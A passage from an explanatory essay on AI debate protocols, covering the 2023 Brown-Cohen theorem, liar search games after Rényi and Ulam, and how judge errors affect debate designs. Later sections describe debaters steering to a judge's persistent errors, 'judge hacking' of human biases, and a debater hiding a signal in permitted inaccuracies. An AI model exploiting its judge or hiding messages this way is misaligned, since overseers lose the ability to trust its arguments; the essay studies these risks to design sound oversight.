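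M can reduce K by voting. If it asks about each of 1,000 passages 101 times and takes the majority answer, K falls from 1,000 to below 3, because no majority is likely to change until more than a third of the answers do. This again assumes that everyone initially approves of every passage. M now has about 100,000 steps, but the debaters do the extra work, and they only predict the answers. Voting helps much less when people are almost evenly divided on a passage, because a small shift can then change the majority.

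### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper covers any problem that a K-Lipschitz M decides in T steps. The protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so a debater defending a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. The verifier asks the judge on the order of K² questions. By the majority bound, about 230 debates are enough for a 99% reliable verdict.

The proof uses a precision parameter, called s here because d stands for depth, which the paper sets to 150K. An honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8s), and the verifier rules against her only if the judge's answers differ from her number by at least 1/(4s). If Bob stops the debate, he therefore wins at most 2% of the time. If he lets it run, Alice's slightly inaccurate numbers correspond to a judge H′ who differs from H by less than 1/s on every question. Because M is K-Lipschitz, this lowers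 her chance of winning by at most K/s, or 1/150. The chance that one of her T estimates is too far off is also at most 2%. She therefore wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)², or about 63%.

If Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob stops the debate when her number differs from his estimate by at least 1/(2s). He almost always notices an error of 3/(4s) or more, and the verifier then confirms it at least 98% of the time. Bob may miss smaller errors, but together they raise the chance of a "yes" by at most 1/150. With allowances for mistakes by Bob and the verifier, a false claim wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

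### Twenty million answers

For K = 1, s is 150, so the verifier needs 192 · s² · ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the disputed question. Bob wins if their average differs from Alice's number by at least 1/600. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge answers no questions.

Running M in full takes at most T answers, so the protocol saves questions only if K² is well below T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this as K = o(√T), meaning K must grow more slowly than the square root of T. With their constants, T must be more than 20 million times K², so for a computation with a billion questions K can be at most 7. The club's accounts have eight leaves and a K of up to 8. At K = 8, a single dispute would take about 1.3 billion answers, whereas the judge could answer all eight questions directly.

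The constants are much larger than the argument needs. The paper uses 2·exp(−u²r/3) as an upper bound on the chance that an average of r answers is off by u or more. Hoeffding's bound, which Holland and colleagues use in their analysis of an extended version of the protocol, is 2·exp(−2u²r). Using it instead cuts the number of answers by a factor of six, to 3.3 million. The choice of s is also cautious. With s = 30, the same proof shows that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 43%, and about 133,000 answers are enough. Amplifying these weaker odds to 99% takes more debates, about 430 by Hoeffding's bound. The proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, uses different constants, and according to the 2023 paper, readers in doubt should trust those.

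A fixed panel of raters could further reduce the number of human answers needed. If the judge is a random member of a panel of 100 people who never change their answers, asking each of them once gives the exact share who hold each view. Alice then has to predict the views of this panel, which may differ from those of people in general.

The precision that Alice needs is harder to relax. With K = 1, if she states 75% and the true share is 75.5%, she will almost certainly lose a true claim once Bob stops the debate at that step. Bob can choose any of the T steps, so he can stop at her worst prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and ask whether approximate predictions could be enough.

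Alice also has to work through all T steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an account of the protocol and its possible extensions, points out that a computation made of steps humans can judge may be too long even for an AI system to write out. Breaking the computation down recursively instead brings back the problem of flaws that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address that problem in their 2025 protocol, in which Bob, not Alice, states the probabilities.

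Alice can also use the permitted inaccuracy to signal a fact that the debate is not about. Holland and colleagues analyse a debater who shifts every probability by less than 1/(16s), up or down depending on the fact. Against an honest Bob, this changes the debater's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points, but over many steps the results reveal the fact. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, the debater could hint that poor maintenance is to blame. To counter this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average deviation over the last W steps. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the threshold can be smaller by a factor of √W, but the verifier has to sample the judge's answers at all W steps.

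### Human answers as the truth

Suppose a study in the caffeine review has a serious statistical flaw that only one rater in ten notices. The protocol treats the distribution of human answers as the truth, so Alice has to state 10% even if she knows the flaw is real. The study will then probably stay in the review, and Bob will have no valid objection.

The distribution does not show why people disagree. If half the raters find a flaw, the raters may have different standards, or they may all be guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest further work on distinguishing random variation from lack of knowledge.

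The Lipschitz condition does offer some protection against human error if the error is small on every question. Let H′ be an ideal judge with whom M gives the right verdict at least two thirds of the time. If H differs from H′ by at most Δ on every question, M still gives the right verdict more often than not as long as KΔ is below 1/6. For K = 1, raters could be up to 16 percentage points too lenient on every study. For K = 10, the limit is below 1.7 points. (This only keeps M's verdict on the right side of one half. The guarantee of 3/5 needs the full two thirds with the actual judge.)

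The condition depends on the largest shift in any answer's probability, so one large error can weaken the guarantee more than many small ones. With a million questions and K = 1, shifting every probability by a tenth of a percentage point can change a thousand answers on average, but it moves the verdict's probability by at most a tenth of a point. If the judge is instead certain to be wrong on one question and right on all the others, Δ is 1 and the bound allows any change in the verdict.

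In some computations that one error would do almost no harm. Suppose one rule picks one of a million answers at random and adopts it as the verdict, while another always adopts the answer to question 1. If the judge is wrong only about question 1, the first rule gives the wrong verdict one time in a million and the second gives it every time. Both rules have K = 1, so identifying computations that survive large errors in a few answers requires a different measure.

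## Search games with a limited number or share of lies

An opponent who chooses where the errors fall can put them all on the answers that matter most, so averaging over many answers doesn't protect against them, but limiting the total number of errors can. Mathematicians have studied such limits mainly through the Rényi–Ulam game. The searcher asks yes-or-no questions to find out which of n objects the answerer has in mind, and the answerer may lie up to k times. The searcher wants to identify the object with certainty in as few questions as possible.

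The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a version of the game in 1961. Stanisław Ulam proposed it again, apparently independently, in his 1976 autobiography. He asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the results. Pelc uses "lie" and "error" interchangeably but considers "error" more fitting for most applications, because they rarely involve deliberate falsehoods except in wartime.

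The problem had already come up in communication theory. In his doctoral thesis, *Block coding with noiseless feedback*, Berlekamp (1964) studied a sender who transmits a message bit by bit over an unreliable line and learns after each bit what arrived. This is the same game, where the message is the object, each bit is an answer, and a flipped bit is a lie.

### Counting the ways to lie

Suppose the searcher has a strategy that always succeeds with q questions. Each run of the game produces a string of q answers, and there are 2^q possible strings. For any one object, the answerer can tell the truth throughout, lie at one question, lie at two, and so on up to k. If C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of q, the answerer has C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,k) ways to answer. They all give different strings, because at the first question where two of them differ, one answer is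 true and the other false. If two objects could produce the same string, the searcher could not tell them apart. Each object therefore needs its own set of strings, which gives the counting bound:

n · (C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,k)) ≤ 2^q.

In the lecture *LIAR!*, Spencer (2003) suggested trying the game with 100 objects, ten questions and at most one lie. Each object needs 11 strings of yes-or-no answers, one with no lies and ten with a single lie, so 100 objects need 1,100. Only 1,024 strings exist, so a skilful answerer can always leave the searcher in doubt.

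Berlekamp's weights extend the same count to the middle of a game. If an object contradicts i of the answers so far and is the right one, the answerer has lied i times and has k − i lies left. With j questions to go, the object's weight is the number of ways to place up to k − i lies among them, C(j,0) + ... + C(j,k−i). An object that contradicts more than k answers is ruled out and has weight zero.

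For any question, the total weights after a "yes" and after a "no" add up to the total before the question. The answerer can therefore always keep at least half of the weight, and wins if the total ever exceeds 2^j with j questions left. The searcher should split the weight as evenly as possible. The search with random errors split probabilities evenly for a similar reason.

### A game with eight objects

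With one lie allowed and j questions left, an object that fits every answer so far has weight j + 1, and an object that contradicts one answer has weight 1. For eight objects, five questions are too few, because the total starting weight, 8 · 6 = 48, is more than 2^5 = 32. Six questions are enough. Suppose the secret number is 2 and the answerer lies at the third question.

| Question: is it ... | Answer | Fit every answer | Contradict one answer | Total weight | Largest weight allowed |
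|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 to 8 | none | 56 | 64 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4? | yes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 28 | 32 |
| 1, 2, 5 or 6? | yes | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 1, 3 or 5? | yes (false) | 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1? | no | none | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 or 2? | yes | none | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2? | yes | none | 2 | 1 | 1 |

After the fourth answer, every remaining number contradicts exactly one answer, so the searcher knows that the answerer has used up the lie. The searcher doesn't yet know which answer was false. It was the first if the number is 5, the second if it is 3, the third if it is 2 and the fourth if it is 1. Two more answers, which must be truthful, identify the number.

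The searcher had to choose the fourth question carefully. If the searcher had asked "Is it 2?", a "no" would have left the numbers 1, 3 and 5 with a total weight of 5, which is more than the 4 a searcher can handle with two questions left.

The counting bound is not always attainable, because the searcher cannot always split the weight evenly. For example, 93 objects with ten questions and one lie just satisfy the bound, since 93 · 11 = 1,023 and the limit is 2^10 = 1,024. But the first question must put at least 47 objects on one side. If the answerer chooses that side, 47 objects keep a weight of 10 each and the other 46 keep a weight of 1. The total is then 516, which exceeds the limit of 2^9 = 512 for the nine remaining questions.

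### One million objects

The table shows the number of questions needed to find one of a million objects. In the second column, the questioner asks each of 20 halving questions 2k + 1 times and takes the majority answer. In the third, the questioner stops repeating a question once k + 1 answers agree, which takes at most 20(k + 1) + k questions because each lie can waste only one answer. In the last column, the questioner can only ask questions of the form "is it above m?".

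| Lies allowed | 2k + 1 repeats | Until k + 1 answers agree | Counting bound | Only "is it above m?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 41 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 62 | 29 | at most 31 |
| 3 | 140 | 83 | 33 | at most 36 |

A searcher who may ask about any set of objects can attain every value in the counting-bound column. Pelc proved this for one lie in 1987 and also determined the exact number of questions needed for every n. Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc proved it for two lies. Hill and Karim proved it for three, as did Negro and Sereno independently.

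Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, describe an easy-to-follow strategy that uses 25 questions. The searcher writes the numbers in binary and asks about each of the 20 digits once. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others contradict exactly one. With five questions left, their total weight is 6 + 20 = 26, and the limit is 32. The searcher then asks whether the secret number is either the one that fits everything or one of 11 of the others. After a "no", the answerer must have used the lie, so the searcher has four reliable answers to distinguish ten candidates. After a "yes", the remaining weight is 5 + 11 = 16, exactly the limit for four questions, and the searcher continues in the same way.

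Each of the first few lies adds four or five questions, about as many as it takes to identify the false answer, since picking one of 20 to 30 answers takes between four and five bits. Later lies add fewer. Pelc's survey gives 36, 40, 43, 46 and 49 questions for four to eight lies, and 3k + 26 for k lies when k is nine or more. These values match the counting bound for nine lies but not for twenty, where the bound is 84 and the true number is 86. When there are many lies, each additional one adds three questions, however well the searcher splits the weights.

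Fixing all the questions in advance requires few extra questions when the number of lies is small. With one lie, according to Pelc, it never takes more than one extra question, and 21 is the smallest number of objects for which that question is needed. Theorem of the Day, a website, describes a version in which seven fixed questions identify a number from 0 to 15 and show which answer, if any, was a lie. Each of the 16 numbers needs eight answer strings, one with no lie and seven with a lie in one position, so together they use all 2⁷ possible strings. For more lies, two batches of questions are enough to reach the counting bound if the number of objects is a sufficiently large power of two. The first batch asks about each binary digit once.

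A ban on repeated questions matters even less. Pelc studied this variant as a model of persistent errors. With one lie and more than three objects, the searcher needs no more questions than without the ban, because questions about different sets of objects can test the same point. But among n objects, only 2^(n−2) different questions separate any given pair (counting a question and its opposite as one), and an answerer who can falsify half of them can make the two objects look equally likely. The search is therefore possible only if the number of lies, k, is below 2^(n−3), which for ten objects means at most 127 lies.

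Knowing that only "no" can be false, as with an inspector who may miss a fault but never reports one that isn't there, also helps surprisingly little. For one such lie and 2²⁰ objects, Cicalese and Mundici showed that the searcher saves only one or two of the 25 questions.

### When only comparisons are possible

Questions about arbitrary sets of numbers are often impractical. In a sorted list or a ledger, the natural question is whether the target lies above or below a given position. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues examined search limited to such comparisons in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, published in full in 1980.

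Rivest and colleagues began with a continuous version, in which the searcher tries to confine a point on a line to a small region. As the cut-off m moves from one end of the line to the other, the weights that would remain after a "yes" and after a "no" change smoothly, and at some point they are equal. A comparison can therefore always split the weight in half, so comparisons do as well as any other questions. The region left at the end may consist of several separate pieces, but k further comparisons always reduce it to one. With n separate objects, a search by comparisons therefore needs at most k questions more than the counting bound. For a million objects, this means at most 26, 31 and 36 questions for one, two and three lies respectively. Aigner and Innes later proved independently that 25 are enough for one lie.

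For a fixed number of lies k, the total is log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n, plus a term of order k log k. *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) shows that the same method needs at most 8 ln n + 5k + 1 comparisons. This bound is much weaker for small k, but it rises by only five comparisons with each additional lie, whereas the increase per lie in the earlier bound keeps growing with k.

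Comparisons can't always match the counting bound exactly, even with one lie. When the number of objects is a large power of two, the searcher can match it with questions about a single interval ("is it between a and b?") if there is one lie, and with questions about two intervals at once if there are two. Cicalese and Rossi (2017) show in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* that four intervals are enough for three lies. Questions about a few intervals are easy to state, whereas a question about an arbitrary set may have to list half a million numbers.

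### Lies as a share of the answers

A fixed number of lies is a generous assumption for a long search, because people who answer more questions usually make more mistakes. Suppose instead that the players agree on a total of q questions, and that the answerer may lie in a share r of them, rounded down to a whole number. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that there is a critical value of r. Below it, the searcher can win with a number of questions proportional to log n. Above it, the searcher cannot win at all once there are enough objects. The critical value depends on the rules:

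| Rule | Critical share | At exactly this share |
|---|---|---|
| The share of lies may not exceed r at any point in the game | 1/2 | The answerer wins with three or more objects |
| Only the total number of lies counts | 1/3 | The answerer wins with five or more objects |
| Only the total counts, and the answerer sees all the questions first | 1/4 | The searcher needs a number of questions proportional to n |

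The last column follows the statement of the theorem by Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*.

In a game of 100 questions with r = 0.3, a limit on the total allows the answerer to tell all 30 lies in a row at the start or save them for the end. A running limit allows at most three lies in the first ten answers. This makes early answers much more reliable, so the searcher can tolerate a larger share of lies.

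The exact values for a fixed number of lies show how the number of questions needed rises as the share of lies approaches one third. If the answerer may lie k times in 3k + 26 questions, the share is k/(3k + 26), which approaches 1/3 as k grows but never reaches it. For a million objects and a limit on the total number of lies, the searcher can win any game of at least 33 questions if a tenth of the answers may be false, 62 if a fifth may be, 101 for a quarter and 251 for 30%. The searcher can also win some shorter games because the number of lies allowed is rounded down. With r = 0.1, for example, the searcher can win with 29 questions but not with 30, because the thirtieth question allows a third lie.

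At an error rate of 10%, the search takes fewer questions when the rate is a strict limit than when errors are random, for which the weighted search took up to 56 questions on average. Random errors can exceed their average rate in an unlucky run, and the searcher has to allow for that. At 30%, the two cases take almost the same number of questions, and at 40%, only the search with random errors is still possible.

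### Why one third is the limit

Three objects, A, B and C, are enough to show that the searcher cannot be sure of finding the right one if the answerer may lie up to L times in q questions, where L is at least q/3. The answerer doesn't have to choose an object in advance. The answerer wins if, after the last question, at least two objects each contradict no more than L answers, because either could then be the right one.

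Any question that distinguishes between the objects puts one of them on one side and two on the other. The answerer always gives the answer that is true of the two, so each answer contradicts at most one object. The answerer does this until some object, say C, has been contradicted L times. If that takes t questions, A and B have been contradicted at most t − L times in total.

From then on, the answerer ignores C. Whenever a question separates A from B, the answerer contradicts whichever has fewer contradictions. The remaining q − t questions add at most q − t contradictions, so A and B finish with at most (t − L) + (q − t) = q − L between them. Since L is at least q/3, this is no more than 2L. The answerer has kept the two counts as even as possible, so neither exceeds L. If no object reaches L contradictions, all three are still possible at the end.

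With nine questions and three lies, for example, the searcher might ask "Is it A?" three times and hear "no" each time. The searcher then asks "Is it B?" six times and hears "no" and "yes" alternately. Each "no" contradicts B, and each "yes" contradicts C. The first "yes" also rules out A. Three answers contradict B and three contradict C, so the searcher cannot choose between them.

The theorem requires at least five objects when the share of lies is exactly one third because the number of lies allowed is rounded down. Five questions allow only one lie, and according to Osthus and Watkinson's figures, they are then enough for three or four objects. With one lie, five objects take six questions, but six questions allow two lies.

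When the share of lies is below one third, Dhagat and colleagues give the searcher a simple strategy, similar to a binary search that can go back a step. Once an answer has placed the target in a block of numbers, the searcher asks whether the target is in the left half. If the answer is "yes", the search moves into that half. If it is "no", the searcher asks about the right half and moves there if the answer is "yes". Two "no" answers contradict the earlier answer that led to the block. At least one of the three must be false, so the searcher discards all three and goes back one level.

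Each lie can therefore waste at most three answers. If a share r of the q answers are lies, the searcher discards at most 3rq answers and keeps at least (1 − 3r)q. Moving down a level takes at most two kept answers, so finding one of 2²⁰ objects takes about 40/(1 − 3r) questions. This is roughly 57 for r = 0.1 and 400 for r = 0.3. Comparisons also work for any share of lies below one third, but Dhagat and colleagues prove a much larger bound for them of 8 log₂ n/(1 − 3r)² questions, which is 16,000 at r = 0.3. Pelc's survey mentions several later improvements.

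Questions about single binary digits fail at any fixed share of lies once there are enough objects. The answerer tells the truth about all the digits except one and uses every lie on that one. Questions about the other digits provide no evidence about it, but each increases the number of lies allowed. If a tenth of the answers may be false, such questions cannot handle more than 512 objects. A false answer to a block question or comparison eventually conflicts with later answers, so the searcher discovers it.

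### Questions shown in advance, and a running limit

If the answerer sees all the questions first, each object has a fixed string of correct answers. The answerer looks for two objects whose strings differ in as few places as possible. In half of those places the answerer gives the answer that fits one object, and in the other half the answer that fits the other, so both objects contradict the same number of answers.

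A question that splits n objects into two groups separates the most pairs when the groups are equal, and even then it separates only n/(2(n − 1)) of all pairs, which is barely more than half for a million objects. With many objects, the average pair therefore differs on at most about half of the questions, so at least one pair must too. The answerer needs to lie on only half of the questions where that pair differs, which is at most about a quarter of all answers.

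Under a running limit of one half, the answerer can win with three objects. The first answer must be true, because half of one rounds down to zero, but the answerer can choose the answer that fits at least two of the objects. After that, the answerer contradicts these two in turn, so neither is ever contradicted by more than half of the answers.

The searcher can win under any running limit below one half, but the obvious method, repeating each question and taking the majority answer, is extremely slow. If the limit is 40% and t answers have already been given, the searcher has to assume that all the lies allowed so far are still available. To guarantee a correct majority from m new answers, half of m must exceed 40% of t + m, so m must be more than 4t. Each question therefore makes the game about five times as long, and twenty halvings multiply its length by about 95 trillion.

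*Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors* (Aslam and Dhagat, 1991) reduced the factor per halving from 5 to 5/3 for comparisons. The searcher counts the contradictions for each object and discards an object once its count exceeds the limit. At 5/3 per halving, the length grows by a factor of about 27,000 over twenty halvings.

If the searcher can ask about any set of objects, a number of questions proportional to log n is enough. Aslam and Dhagat prove this with a board game in which each object is a chip that moves forward one space whenever an answer contradicts it. A boundary line advances by r spaces per question, and chips beyond it are eliminated. In the first phase, the searcher asks each question about a set containing half the chips on every space. For a limit of r = 40% and a million objects, this phase takes about 690 questions and leaves on the order of log n chips.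 The searcher then lines up the remaining chips and asks about every other one until only a constant number are left, and chooses among these by repeating questions. Borgstrom and Kosaraju later showed that order log n questions are also enough when the searcher can only ask comparisons, for any running limit below one half.

### What changes the thresholds

The searcher could also send the questions in batches, a middle course between fixing them all in advance and choosing each one after the last answer. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022), in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, proved that a few batches give almost the full advantage of choosing questions one at a time. For any share of lies below one third, a fixed number of batches is enough, whatever the number of objects, and the total number of questions grows only by a constant factor. The number of batches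 must rise without limit as the share approaches one third.

Gupta and colleagues also consider an opponent who can delete answers but not falsify them. The searcher can then succeed despite losing almost any share of the answers below 100%, or up to half of them if all the questions are fixed in advance. A missing answer does much less damage than a false one because the searcher knows which question to ask again.

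A searcher who may name more than one object can tolerate more lies. According to Gupta and Zhang (2024), in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, the critical share rises from 1/3 to exactly 3/7, or about 43%, if the searcher may end with two candidates. The three-object argument no longer works because the searcher now succeeds even with two objects left open. For a list of ℓ candidates, the same paper gives a critical share of at most 1/2 − 1/(2^(ℓ+2) − 2), which is 7/15, or about 47%, for three candidates. Borgstrom and Kosaraju had already shown that for any share below one half, order log n comparisons can narrow the search to a constant number of objects.

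It is less clear how many questions, q, the searcher needs. When a share r of the answers may be false, there are about 2^(qH(r)) ways to place the lies, where H(r) is the binary entropy. The counting bound therefore requires q to be at least about log₂ n/(1 − H(r)), the same leading term as for random errors. The limit of 1 − H(r) bits per answer also applies to searches that end with a list of candidates. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) notes that how close a search can come to such limits is poorly understood, unless the list may be a large constant size.

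### Lies without a limit

Forbidding the answerer to lie twice in a row is not enough to make the search possible. If the searcher is deciding between two objects, the answerer can favour them in turn. Whichever object is the right one, every second answer is then false and no two lies are consecutive. Czyzowicz, Lakshmanan and Pelc studied rules that forbid one particular sequence of true and false answers, and found that the search is possible under only four of them: never lying, never telling the truth, never following a lie with a true answer, and never following a true answer with a lie. By contrast, a rule that allows at most one lie in any three consecutive answers does make the search possible, because it keeps the share of lies low.

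An answerer who always lies is as useful as one who never lies, since the searcher can reverse every answer. But if the answerer may lie any number of times, all 2^q strings of answers are possible for every object. Each object then has a weight of 2^q, and the counting bound becomes n · 2^q ≤ 2^q. This holds only if n is one, when there is nothing to search for. The answers carry no information about the object, however many questions the searcher asks.

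## Which search results carry over to debate

A halving search and a recursive debate both repeatedly split a large problem in two, and in both a single wrong answer can lead to the wrong result. But the results on search with lies assume that the questioner is honest, may ask any question, may get a new answer by repeating a question, and learns everything from the one player who may lie. Search strategies depend on the questioner being honest, and proofs that a search is impossible depend on nobody else helping the questioner. Neither kind of result can be applied to debate without checking these assumptions.

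### Four assumptions of the search game

A searcher wants to find the object, so asks whichever question splits the remaining weight most evenly. In a debate, the debaters choose the questions, and one of them may gain from a wrong verdict. Choosing the branch at random would take this choice away from Bob. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Bob draws the branch with probabilities calculated from Alice's breakdown and her stated answers. But Alice still writes the breakdown, so she can split the club's spending by date instead of by supplier if the judge misreads dates. Holland and colleagues point out that even a debater who makes only correct claims decides which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order.

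The second assumption, that any question is allowed, fails because a human judge can only answer small questions. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with a similar restriction, in which each question may cover only a limited number of objects. A judge who can inspect at most 100 steps at a time may need more than 10,000 questions to find one bad step among 2²⁰, even if every answer is correct, because each "no" rules out at most 100 steps.

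The third assumption, that a repeated question may get a new answer, fails if the judge's error is persistent. A searcher who is not allowed to repeat a question can usually ask about a different set of objects, but once a debate has narrowed the dispute to a single leaf, there may be no other question to ask.

The last assumption is that every answer comes from the liar. The common error models listed in *The entropy of lies* (2018) all limit the liar's errors, because the searcher has no other source of answers. In a debate, most of the statements come from the debaters, and a dishonest debater may lie in every statement it makes. The verdict can still be right, because an honest opponent can point out which statement is false. Debate is better off than search here because only the judge's errors need a limit.

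### One dispute, two designs

Suppose Alice has kept a ledger with 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, and a running balance after each one. She says the final balance is right, and Bob says it is wrong.

In a halving design, the judge first says whether the balance is still right after entry 524,288. Depending on the answer, the next question is about the middle of the earlier or the later half, and this halving continues. The judge's answers alone determine where the search goes, so the bounds for search by comparisons apply, including the limit of one third on the share of lies.

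In this design, a judge who can tell whether the balance is right after half the entries can probably also tell whether it is right after the last one, which would settle the dispute immediately. So the halving questions are worth asking only if someone needs to know which entry is wrong.

In a pointing design, such as the simplest protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice must first hand over the whole ledger, and Bob then names one entry he considers wrong. The judge answers one question, whether the balance after that entry follows from the balance before it. If up to k answers may be lies, asking the question 2k + 1 times guarantees a correct majority.

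| Lies the judge may tell | Halving: questions to the judge | Pointing: questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 3 |
| 2 | at most 31 | 5 |
| 3 | at most 36 | 7 |

The pointing design also works as long as fewer than half of the answers about the disputed entry are lies. In the search game, an answerer who may lie in a third of the answers wins by keeping three objects as candidates. In the debate, the entry is either right or wrong, so a majority of the answers is enough to decide which.

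However, repeating a question helps in the worst case only if the limit on lies holds within each dispute. Suppose a judge settles 1,000 disputes, and an opponent may falsify a tenth of all the answers and choose which. With one question per dispute, the opponent can falsify 100 answers and so reverse 100 verdicts. With three questions per dispute, the opponent can falsify 300 answers, but reversing a verdict takes only two, so the opponent can reverse 150. As the number of repetitions grows, the number of verdicts the opponent can reverse approaches 200.

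Li and colleagues note that in a debate of the pointing type, the judge has to give only one answer, but the debaters have to work through the entire tree. That is realistic for a ledger with a million entries, but infeasible for a question that splits into ten sub-questions at each of twenty levels, which has 10²⁰ leaves.

### Steering to a persistent error

The 2k + 1 repetitions don't help against a persistent error, so the pointing design loses its advantage, and the freedom to point becomes a danger.

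Suppose every entry in Alice's ledger is correct, but each has an independent one-in-a-million chance that the judge will persistently take it for wrong. If Bob picks an entry blindly, he wins one time in a million. If he can predict the judge's errors, he wins whenever the ledger contains at least one such entry. With 2²⁰ entries, that happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(2²⁰), or about 65%. If the chance of error per entry is one in ten million, Bob still wins about 10% of the time.

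Bob has no such choice in the halving design, where the search always visits the same twenty positions if the ledger is correct and the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who is persistently wrong about one position in a million, at random, has about a one in 50,000 chance of being wrong about any of those twenty. Pointing is therefore better against fresh errors, but it can be far worse against persistent ones.

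A judge's average error rate is misleading because it measures how often the judge is wrong about typical questions, while the verdict depends on the question a debater chose. Irving argues that in debate generally, a judge who is rarely wrong about ordinary questions offers no safety if trained debaters concentrate on unusual ones.

Alice can steer too when she is dishonest. She has to put at least one false entry in the ledger, but she can choose which. If the judge overlooks only one type of false entry in a thousand, she can use that type. Bob will correctly point to the false entry, but the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

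An honest debater can also choose questions with the judge's weaknesses in mind. If Alice's ledger contains three false entries, and the judge would independently overlook each with a probability of 10%, the judge would overlook all three only one time in a thousand. If Bob knows which ones the judge will recognise as false, he can point to one of those. This gives a dishonest Alice a reason to use only one false entry if she can. An honest Alice has no comparable defence, because Bob decides which of her correct entries to dispute.

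Neither debater has to intend any of this, since training rewards whatever wins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

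Asking several people helps if their persistent errors differ. Suppose three judges each misjudge one entry in a ledger of a million, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same entry is about three in a million, so even if Bob knows all three judges well, he will almost certainly find no entry that the majority gets wrong. Irving and colleagues proposed a majority vote of randomly chosen judges in 2018, and Chen and colleagues suggest either rephrasing the question or asking several people.

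A majority vote is less accurate than a single person when most people make the same error. If 40% of people misread a date, the majority of 101 randomly chosen people is wrong about 2% of the time. If 60% misread it, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single person. Bob will look for questions that most people get wrong, and the average error rate across all questions doesn't show how many of these there are.

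### Questioning a debater's copies

Pointing works only if Alice can't change her story after Bob has chosen where to attack. This is easy to ensure with a written ledger, but harder with claims in ordinary language, because Alice can leave their meaning open.

Suppose the club received a bill in September and paid it in October, and Alice has left it out of the accounts altogether. Bob can dispute only one quarter. If he disputes July to September, Alice defends that quarter by replying that a bill counts on the day the club pays it. If he disputes October to December, she defends that quarter by replying that a bill counts on the day of the invoice.

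*Cross-examination* lets Bob hold Alice to one date. Before choosing a quarter, he asks separate copies of her which date counts. The copies can't communicate, and they don't know which quarter he will dispute. If they agree, he disputes the quarter that their answer makes false. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination into AI debate in 2020, according to the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

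The formal definition in the 2023 paper lets both debaters and the verifier question independent copies of either debater. It also lets the verifier read only selected parts of the debate. To get independent copies of a language model, a developer can run the same model several times, or use one copy and remove the earlier messages from its context.

The judge's gain from cross-examination is clearest in a computation with a lot of intermediate data. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ entries updates a table of 1,000 account balances. Without cross-examination, the 2023 paper uses a halving protocol in which the debaters do the searching. Alice states the complete table at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this within that half until one step is left. The judge still has to check that each of Alice's twenty tables is valid, a total of 20,000 balances. With cross-examination,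 Alice commits to the whole computation, Bob names one step, and the judge reads only the few balances that this step uses.

Commitment also mattered in the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. The honest debater's win rate was 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but fell to 74.4% when the liar could adapt to the pixels already revealed.

Cross-examination limits what the debaters can do, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge misreads the date on a receipt, getting the same date from every copy of Alice doesn't fix the error.

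### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read for the honest debater to always be able to win. The function's input has n bits, and two debaters with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers. The judge, or verifier, follows a fixed procedure and can read any bit of the input or the debate, choosing each one based on the bits read so far. The length of the debate doesn't count toward this number.

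The simplest example is the rule that all 2²⁰ entries must be correct, where each entry is a single bit showing whether it is correct. The debater who denies this names an incorrect entry using 20 bits, and the judge reads those bits and then the entry, for a total of 21. No protocol can use fewer, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier results, can reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 different positions, so at least one entry would never affect the verdict. By the same argument, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits for any function that depends on all n of its input bits. A judge who may choose which bits to read at random and be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3.

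The upper bound covers any function that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a simple rule, such as AND or OR. If the circuit has s gates, the debate query complexity is at most log₂(s) + 3. The proof uses pointing:

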